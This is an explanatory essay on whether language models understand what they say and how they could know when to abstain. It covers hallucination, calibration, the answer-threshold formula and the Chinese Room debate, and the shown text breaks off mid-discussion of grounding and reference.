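# Whether AI systems understand what they say, and whether they know when not to answer

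## What it means to answer, to understand and to abstain

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer questions fluently on almost any topic, but people disagree about whether they understand the words in a question and in their own reply or merely produce words that fit. A separate question is whether a model can detect that it lacks an answer and then decline to give one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement presented as fact. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer because the system does not know or because the question has no answer.

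Understanding and knowing when not to answer need not go together. A pocket calculator correctly shows an error message when someone divides by zero, but nobody thinks it understands division. A student can understand an exam question and still make up an answer instead of admitting they don't know it.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". These probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable values, called weights,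 that developers tune during training. In the usual design, the transformer, each token starts as a generic list of numbers, which successive layers revise based on the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to reflect a link with "class".

To turn a table of probabilities into a reply, the program picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Random drawing is one reason the same question can get different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three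 different wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

The probabilities add up to one at every step of this procedure, so it always produces a token and has no separate way to stay silent. "I don't know" is a string of tokens, just as "15-06" is, and giving it more probability leaves less for the dates. In the mathematical model used by Kalai and colleagues, the possible responses to a birthday question are the 365 dates and "I don't know", and both the true date and "I don't know" count as valid. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that language models commonly give every string some positive probability. Such a model can always produce a false date or an admission of ignorance, and how often it produces each depends on how the probability is divided between them.

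Developers train a model in two stages, and the first does little to teach it to say "I don't know". During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from sources such as books and websites. People do write "I don't know" in such text, but they are describing their own ignorance, which is no guide to what the model has learned. People who don't know a stranger's birthday usually write nothing about it. During post-training, developers train the model further on sample replies and human rankings of replies, and they can teach it to admit ignorance. They can also leave the model as it is and add a separate check that replaces doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a question-and-answer database is joined to a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates,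 but it can barely hold a conversation.

A system has to learn to abstain, or its makers have to add that ability, and many current systems have some of it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites results from a factual quiz in which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. The claim that a language model always outputs an answer is therefore true only if any text counts as an answer.

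The token-by-token procedure does not by itself show whether a model understands what it says. Some people argue that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot understand anything. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They object that post-training optimizes models for more than prediction, and that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Kalai and colleagues add that a human speaker also produces one word at a time. These points do not prove that models understand, and answering that question requires first saying what "understand" means.

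### Three senses of understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose that every claim about machine understanding should specify S and T in the question "does S understand T?" S is the system, which might be language models as a class, one particular trained model, a model with access to the internet, or a model and the person prompting it, taken as a unit. T is whatever the system is supposed to understand, such as the meanings of words, English syntax, a patient or a branch of physics. A yes for one pair does not guarantee a yes for another. People also use the word "understanding" in at least three senses, and often conflate them when arguing about language models.

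The first is semantic understanding, the grasp of what words and sentences mean. A person who understands "The kettle is empty" knows what kettles are, knows what would make the sentence true, and can infer that nothing will pour out of the kettle. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp requires, particularly whether it requires some connection between words and the things they stand for.

Somebody can understand every word of "the distance fallen grows with the square of the time" and still have little grasp of mechanics. Philosophers often describe grasping a subject as seeing how its parts are connected, and this kind of understanding comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues show why it is difficult to detect with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes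 half of *g* times the time squared, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and gets 76%. Anyone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, but those who care about what is inside the program will prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time, which the table does not. If a time is missing from the table, EQUATION still gives a prediction and LOOK-UP gives none, so LOOK-UP's 83% depended as much on the test items as on the program.

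The third sense is the conscious experience of meaning, such as what it is like to take in a sentence or to know what love is. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter knows the dictionary definition, but her mother means that she has not experienced love. Philosophers disagree on whether understanding in general requires consciousness. Those who think it does might point to imagination, since a person can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. On the other side, people often feel that they understand something when they do not, which is a reason not to base understanding on that feeling. There is no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience, so a debate that depends on this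 sense will not be settled soon.

The dispute over whether language models understand what they say is mainly about semantic understanding. Millière and Buckner ask whether the sentences a model produces mean anything in themselves or whether readers project meaning onto strings that look like human sentences. In Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known sceptical argument, a person answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any of them. A chatbot's grasp of medicine still matters to anyone deciding whether to take its medical advice, but a high score in medicine would not settle whether its sentences mean anything, and neither would showing that it feels nothing.

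### Questions that deserve an abstention

Ignorance is the most familiar reason for declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, places it under the "model knowledge" perspective, under which a system should abstain when it is not confident enough that its output is correct. Adam Kalai's birthday is an example. Some people know the date, and a model with a search engine or different training data might find it.

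With other questions the trouble lies in the question itself:

- Nobody knows the answer. No record tells what Julius Caesar ate on the morning of his tenth birthday, and a larger model would not help. OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate*, its web summary of the 2025 paper, concludes from such questions that accuracy will never reach 100%.
- The question rests on a false premise. "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no correct direct answer, since she won two. A good reply says so.
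- The question is underspecified. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another a closed-end fund, and the third a "Perfect Guard Group". The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, among other things, and none of the three asked where the user had come across them.
- The context is missing. A user asks what clause 4 of the contract requires and forgets to attach the contract.

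Wen and colleagues also include conflicts of knowledge, for instance when a document supplied with the question contradicts what the model learned in training.

What makes a reply useful depends on the reason for abstaining. A bare "I don't know" is adequate for Caesar's breakfast. For Curie's third prize, it doesn't correct the user's mistake, and for the contract, asking for the attachment would solve the problem. The reason also affects how a system could detect that it should abstain. Low confidence in the best available answer is a natural sign of a gap in knowledge, but Wen and colleagues warn that confidence is a poor measure of whether a question is answerable at all. Asked about Curie's third prize, a model might assign a high probability to 1911, the year of her second, because that year so often appears near her name.

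Abstentions also vary in form. A system can say that it doesn't know, say that it is unable to assist, reject the question, set out several views without choosing among them, or answer cautiously with a disclaimer. Some replies both abstain and answer, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…" Wen and colleagues class these as partial abstention.

The survey uses "abstention" to include safety refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent. These can look the same as abstaining out of ignorance, but the causes have little in common. A system that refuses for safety may be highly confident of the correct answer, and the more it knows, the more important the refusal becomes. A system that abstains from giving someone's birthday because it does not know the date no longer needs to abstain once it learns it. The survey's formula scores separately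 whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response accord with human values. The system declines entirely if any score is zero and answers if all are one. Between those extremes, the designer chooses how to combine the scores. Abstention in the narrower and more usual sense depends only on answerability and confidence, so refusing many dangerous requests does not show that a model can recognize its own ignorance.

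### Confidence and calibration

To abstain sensibly when it doesn't know the answer, a system needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right, called its confidence. The system may state its confidence in words or numbers, or researchers may read it from the model's internal workings. Confidence is useful when it matches how often the system is right, a property called calibration.

Suppose a system answers ten questions and states 70% confidence in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about seven of the ten answers will be right. If only four are right, it is overconfident, and if all ten are right, it is underconfident. Ten questions are far too few to establish that a system is well calibrated, because one that is right only half the time will still get seven or more right about one time in six.

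The idea is older than language models. Kalai and colleagues trace their use of it to A. P. Dawid's 1982 work and explain it with a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. At a minimum, the average forecast should match the share of rainy days. A stricter requirement is that the two also match on the days when the forecast exceeded some chosen level. Dawid's requirement is stricter still. For every forecast value, it must rain on that fraction of the days that received it, so it must rain on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%.

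A system can be perfectly calibrated and still give little useful information. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and meet Dawid's criterion, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. On the ten questions, system A gives every answer 70% confidence and gets seven right. System B gives five answers 100% confidence and gets all five right, and gives the other five 40% confidence and gets two right. Both are calibrated and both score seven out of ten, but only system B's confidence levels indicate which answers to withhold. To abstain well, a system needs confidence levels that separate right answers from wrong ones as well as being calibrated.

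Calibration does not make a system abstain, either. A model with no information about a birthday could give each of 365 dates a probability of 1 in 365. Each date would be right 1 time in 365, so the model would be perfectly calibrated, but if it picked a date at random and printed it, the answer would almost always be wrong. To abstain, the model would also need a rule for when a probability is too low to justify an answer. Models fresh from pretraining are often quite well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

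### The answer threshold

Whether to answer depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, where *L* is the penalty. If the probability of being correct is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining brings 0 for certain, so answering pays when *p* is greater than *L*(1 − *p*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives

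*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*) = *t*.

The quantity *t* is the answer threshold. With a penalty of 3, it is 0.75. A system that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from giving it, and should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, and should answer. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty for a chosen threshold, *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75, an error that the 2026 article corrects.) When there is no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, and any guess that has a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

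A penalty for errors is equivalent to a reward for abstaining. Adding *L* to all three scores and dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and *t* for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct.

The reasoning comes from pattern recognition, where a machine may pass a doubtful case to a person instead of classifying it. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow set out the optimal rule for such rejections and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. In the now common formulation, given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a correct classification costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. The machine should reject a case whenever the probability of the most likely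 class is no higher than 1 − *c*. This is equivalent to the answer threshold with *c* = 1 / (1 + *L*), so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a rejection cost of 0.25.

To apply Chow's rule, a system needs to know only whether each answer's probability of being correct is above or below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the system should answer if the probability is above 0.8. A probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same decision as one of 0.96.

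The system does have to place its confidence on the correct side of the threshold. With a penalty of 3, system B from the ten-question example answers the five questions it is sure of, declines the rest and scores 5. System A is 70% confident on every question, so it declines them all and scores 0. Either system would score −2 by answering all ten. A third system that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time would answer every question and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. This failure is common in practice. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 how abstentions would be scored, all four did worse at the two higher thresholds than a system that always abstained.

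Whoever uses the formula has to choose the size of *L*. The published OpenAI guidance that Kalai and colleagues cite ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers, and the right numbers differ from case to case. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up load limit for an elevator could kill someone. If the penalty for getting the acronym wrong is 1, a system that is 60% sure should guess. The penalty for the elevator should be much higher, so a system that is 60% sure of the load limit should decline to answer.

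## The argument that processing symbols is not understanding

A program can withhold a doubtful elevator load limit by comparing a probability with a threshold, without knowing what an elevator is. The philosopher John Searle thought that every program lacks such understanding, however good its answers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

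Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because its makers had given it a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

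### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He has rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by their shapes, and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and a reader outside would find both sets of answers equally good, though Searle understands only the English stories.

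People had run programs by hand before. In 1948, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of plain instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, reduces Searle's reasoning to two premises and a conclusion. Dividing the second premise into two shows more clearly what his critics reject:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
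2. A person who knows no Chinese could run that program by hand.
3. That person would not come to understand Chinese by running it.
4. Therefore, strong AI is false.

In 1984, Searle added a more general argument. Programs operate on symbols by their form alone (syntax). Thoughts are about things, so minds have contents (semantics). Syntax is not enough for semantics, so running a program is not enough for having a mind. The room is his evidence for the claim that syntax is not enough. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", and much of the later debate uses that word.

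Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that think. He allowed that an artificial brain with the same causal powers would think too. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, but he wrote that the computer's understanding was zero, unlike his own partial understanding of German.

### The systems reply

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they deny that he is the thing that runs the program. In their view, he is one component of a system, like the processor in a computer, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. They hold that the whole system understands Chinese. This challenges premise 2, because a person who only carries out the steps does not run the program by himself.

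Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle adds that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it uses a program to turn the right inputs into the right outputs. A stomach also has inputs and outputs and can be described as processing information, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

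Memorizing the rules protects premise 2, but premise 1 still assumes that any understanding would belong to whoever runs the program. Several critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that a running program could create a second mind, distinct from the person doing the work. David Cole imagines someone outside writing, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not give Searle's height or his breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone with a different history and different beliefs, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show that no one understands. Jack Copeland similarly argues that parts of a person's brain solve equations that let the person catch a cricket ball, even if the person could not solve them.

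These critics are right that "the man does not understand" does not entail "nothing here understands". But they have not shown that a second mind exists. In 1980 the main evidence for one was the quality of the answers, and Searle could fairly object that whether good answers prove understanding was the question at issue.

### The robot reply

Some people reply that a computer's symbols could acquire meaning through causal contact with the things they stand for, for example if the computer were inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs that could find a hamburger and pick it up. They accept all three premises and agree that a program on its own is not enough for understanding, but they deny that this rules out understanding in every programmed computer.

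Searle points out that this gives up strong AI, since understanding now depends on something besides the program. He then puts the man inside the robot. The man doesn't know that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, or that some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. For him, the camera only adds more symbols to sort.

Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a little man passing symbols along is the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every kind would fail. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Another problem is that Searle's answer shows only that the man inside doesn't know what the camera sees, whereas the claim was about the robot. To conclude that the robot doesn't know either, Searle needs his answer to the systems reply to succeed.

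### The brain-simulator reply

A third group of critics imagines a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it, rather than one that matches symbols using a restaurant script. They argue that if we deny that the machine understands the story, we have no reason to say that the speaker does. The machine shares only the formal pattern of the speaker's brain activity, so these critics are rejecting the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics.

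In Searle's answer, the man operates a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. He opens and closes valves according to his English instructions, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the order of the neuron firings but leaves out what the brain's biology causes, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

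The water-pipe version of the Chinese room argument is weaker than the original. Readers can imagine being the man in the room and notice that the symbols would mean nothing to them, but they can't imagine being the pipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the argument therefore depends on a feeling that waterworks don't understand. Leibniz relied on the same feeling when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would find only parts pushing on one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't see any sign of understanding either.

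Paul and Patricia Churchland showed how such a feeling can mislead. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false. The room stays dark because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different problem by imagining surgeons who replace a speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right, the speaker would at some point stop meaning anything by the words, but their behaviour would not change to show when this happened.

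### The octopus test

Searle grants the machine perfect answers and denies that it understands. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked whether a system could learn to give such answers from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, written

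*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents. Each member of *M* is a pair (*e*, *i*), and to understand *e* is to recover *i*. Somebody who says "It's cold in here" may intend to get a window closed. Intents of this sort concern things outside language. A corpus of text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to form cannot learn the relation between them.

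They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

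O handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it worked. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and cannot build anything from the instructions. It can reply as B did to similar messages, for example by praising the idea. This may satisfy A, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. O has no stock reply that would help, and A realizes too late that B is no longer the one replying.

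The story therefore implies that a text-only system will manage routine exchanges but fail when a new situation requires it to connect words with things. Such failures have been harder to find in later chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT readily explains what a hamburger is and how it differs from the word "hamburger". A current chatbot will also give specific advice about bears and sticks.

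That does not quite refute Bender and Koller. O heard only the conversation of two people, whereas a model's training text often runs to trillions of words and includes advice about bears and plans for catapults, so little that A could ask would be new to it. Chatbots also learn from human rankings of their replies, and many process images, so they no longer learn from form alone. But the expected failures were the part of the story that anyone could check, and they no longer support its conclusion. Someone who still holds that a text-trained model lacks meaning must say, as Searle does, that it can give good advice about bears without understanding the word "bear", and must rely on his arguments to defend that claim.

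### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase for this position, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine, without reference to meaning.

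Their main concern was the effect on people who read the output. When people interpret a text, they imagine somebody who meant something by it, even when no such person exists. They may therefore trust fluent text that passes on prejudice or falsehood. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper also covers the energy use of large models and training data too vast for anyone to document properly.

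Many people now use "stochastic parrot" to mean that models only repeat what they have read, which is false. Millière and Buckner contrast language models with "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up each reply in a giant store of possible conversations. Models do memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The original 2021 description, by contrast, allows for new combinations of words. Its claim that these combinations lack meaning relies on the reasoning behind the octopus story, so the parrot comparison adds no evidence for it.

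### Whether learning makes a difference

Schank's group wrote its program and scripts by hand, whereas a language model gets its weights from training. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, a newsletter essay, argues that this difference defeats Searle's argument. The man in the room has a manual that gives him the correct output, but a network starts training without one. It guesses, receives feedback on how far off it was, and changes the strength of its connections until its guesses are good. According to the essay, it builds a map of meaning in the process.

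The essay gives a small example that places animals on two axes, lethality and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A language model's map has thousands of dimensions, and on it "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". If positions on this map determine the output, then "syntax but no semantics" may describe the programs of 1980 but not a language model. In the 2026 preprint *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi agree with Searle that his original room understands nothing, because its primitive rulebook has no model of meaning, but they think language models do have one. Andy Clark similarly held in 1991 that Searle was right about Schank's program but wrong to extend the point to neural networks.

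Searle wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and applied to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A trained network fits that description, and the man in Searle's Chinese room could do its arithmetic with a pencil. A model with 7 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. At one multiplication a second, he would spend more than 220 years on a single token and know no more Chinese at the end. He could also do the training by hand, since training is a program too. How a rulebook was written does not affect whether following it teaches anyone Chinese.

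The contrast between an empty rulebook and a rich map is also less sharp than it looks, because the first batch of symbols in Searle's room is a script, a structured store of knowledge about restaurants. Searle knew this and still denied that anything understood the stories, because the man doesn't know that the script is about restaurants. He could say the same about a map of animals. The Nonzero essay answers the objection that such a map only relates words to one another by pointing out that many models now take images and can recognize an apple through a phone's camera. But this is the robot reply, which Searle has already responded to by supposing that some of the man's symbols come from a camera.

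Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, gives another reason to think that learning does not turn symbol processing into understanding. A model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, so fluency is evidence of statistical structure, not of meaning. This is right about fluency, but it is less persuasive about a model trained on real text, because that model can also answer questions about medicine or restaurants, which the nonsense model could not do.

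The formal argument still applies to systems that learn, because a person could run a trained network by hand and still not understand Chinese. But learning does strengthen the systems reply. In 1980, Searle could complain that his critics had little evidence of understanding besides correct answers. Defenders of the reply can now point to structure inside a network, which researchers can inspect and alter, and ask whether it tracks the things the words are about. Even if it does, whether it amounts to meaning depends on what gives words meaning.

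### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle changed the argument's conclusion in his later summaries. In 2010, he wrote that the Chinese room argument had shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this change.

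The Chinese room cannot show that understanding requires consciousness. The man in it is fully conscious and understands no Chinese, so his case shows only that consciousness is not enough for understanding. Krzanowski makes the same point with a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs but cannot read them. The copier is awake, attentive and acting on purpose, yet the signs mean something only to an Egyptologist. According to Krzanowski, the copier lacks a commitment to how things are, which would make the copied signs correct or incorrect for the copier. He expressly leaves open whether understanding also requires consciousness.

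Some argue that understanding requires conscious experience. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote the mathematician Roger Penrose, who holds that understanding, in normal usage, requires some awareness. The philosopher Terry Horgan goes further and traces intentionality itself to states with a felt character. Stevan Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding. Penrose's appeal to usage is weak evidence, since people don't decide what toddlers and dogs experience before saying that they understand some words.

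Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi take the opposite view. They separate the structure of meaning from conscious access to it, using the mathematical concept of a group as an example. When Évariste Galois introduced the concept, it already had consequences that only later mathematicians discovered. The paper concludes that meaning extends beyond anyone's experience of it, and that a system that responds to its structure can therefore understand without being conscious. The example supports only the first conclusion. A textbook on group theory also contains structure that no reader has noticed, without understanding any of it. To reach the second conclusion, they must also assume that responding appropriately to such structure is a form of understanding, which Searle denies.

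The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better case against tying understanding to experience. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you reply "12", but you consciously seemed to hear a question about 10 and 14. If experience decides what you understood, you misunderstood a question that you answered correctly. The entry also considers zombies, imaginary creatures that talk and act exactly as people do but have no experience. If understanding requires consciousness, zombies understand nothing, yet no conversation could reveal this, and natural selection could not have favoured real understanding over whatever zombies have in its place. A person can accept this and still hold that understanding requires consciousness, but understanding would then make no difference to how anyone uses language.

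Asking the system whether it understands does not help. In a 2024 exchange reported in the encyclopedia, ChatGPT first replied that it understood English words. When the questioner brought up Searle's argument, it replied that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". Its training text includes both claims, made by people, so neither reply is good evidence about what, if anything, it experiences.

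## How a model's words could have meaning

When a language model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", a reader takes the sentence to be a true statement about Paris and France. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's sentence is itself about Paris, or is about Paris only because the reader interprets it that way. Their answers depend on what they think gives words their meaning.

### The symbol grounding problem

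In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could have meaning within a system, and not only for the people who interpret them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. He thought someone who already spoke another language might manage this with great difficulty, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could not. In his view, a program that works only on symbols is in the same position as the person with no first language.

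Harnad's solution was to connect basic words to the senses. A system would keep copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would also learn from experience which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" would name whatever has those features. Words grounded in this way could then define others, such as "zebra" as a horse with stripes. A word like "capital" may need a long chain of definitions, but the chain has to end in something that the system has sensed. By this standard, "Paris is the capital of France" has no more meaning within a text-only model than it has within a printed atlas.

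Harnad was criticizing programs that apply explicit rules to arbitrary symbols, and he hoped that neural networks would help solve the problem. Language models are neural networks, and they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the problem remains, because relating vectors to other vectors does not explain how any of them comes to be about anything.

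They also point out that people use "grounding" to mean five different things. A word may be linked to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to what speakers agree on in conversation, or to a store of knowledge. These four kinds connect a representation only to other representations, whose meaning also needs explaining. The fifth kind, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as "Paris" is connected to the city. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

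### Sixteen possible positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the answers with four yes-or-no questions:

- Do a model's words have inferential meaning, which comes from their relations to other words?
- Do they refer to things because of the model's internal structure?
- Do they refer because of external causes, such as the people who wrote the training text?
- Do external causes give reference only to chatbots, which developers have trained further on dialogue and human feedback?

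Four such yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of answers. In a footnote, Søgaard observes that answering yes to the third arguably rules out answering yes to the fourth, which would leave 12. He finds defenders for five positions and prefers a sixth.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference from internal structure | Reference from external causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | No |
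| Inferential meaning only | Yes | No | No |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Communicative chains | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only for chatbots |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Søgaard lists Searle, and Bender and Koller, under "syntax only". On that view, the model's sentence about Paris is only a well-formed string. He suspects that these critics really mean to deny that a model's words refer to anything, because models plainly draw inferences. To infer from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle, a system needs some record that cars are vehicles, and models make such inferences in sentences they have never seen. A critic can reply that this is still only syntax. Søgaard admits that the line between syntax and inferential meaning is hard to draw, so the disagreement here may be partly about words.

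### Meaning from inferential role

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended language models with conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word's meaning comes from the role it plays in a person's reasoning. Someone who accepts that Paris is the capital of France can infer that France has a capital and that Lyon isn't the capital. If a model reliably makes the same inferences, then on this theory the model's sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has at least some of the meaning it has for people. Piantadosi and Hill note that many meaningful words don't refer to anything one could point to. The clearest cases are logical words such as "and". Anyone who infers "A and B" from "A" and "B", and infers both "A" and "B" from "A and B", seems to understand "and" completely.

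Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern. In an AND gate, the output is on only when both inputs are on. But the gate does not mean "and", because its inputs are voltages, not statements. They conclude that following the rules for "and" gives the word its meaning only if the sentences on either side already mean something.

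Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more general problem. Indefinitely many networks of ideas are consistent, and something has to connect ours to the actual world. In any text, we could let "Paris" stand for Rome and "France" for Italy, and every inference would remain valid if we changed what all the other words stand for to match. So the inferences can't be what makes "Paris" refer to Paris.

One possible reply to this objection is that people can learn new words from descriptions. In the linguist Christopher Manning's example, a person who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns something about the word from being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, answers that this helps only someone who already knows what some of the other words mean. The same is true of the easier version of Harnad's dictionary example.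 Inferential role can explain how a speaker adds one word to a vocabulary, but not how a whole vocabulary comes to be about the world. Søgaard counts Piantadosi and Hill among those who accept this limit and claim that models have inferential meaning but not reference.

### Reference from internal structure

Defenders of the "internal structure" position think a sufficiently detailed network of relations gives words reference. They argue that if the relations among a model's vectors for "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" match the relations among the cities, the match could make "Paris" stand for Paris. An individual vector doesn't have to resemble a city any more than a dot on a map does.

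Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by lining up the word vectors of two languages by their overall shape, without giving the computer any word pairs. Søgaard's main argument is that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax and inferential relations. Researchers have also matched the vectors of language models with those of systems trained on images and with recordings of brain activity.

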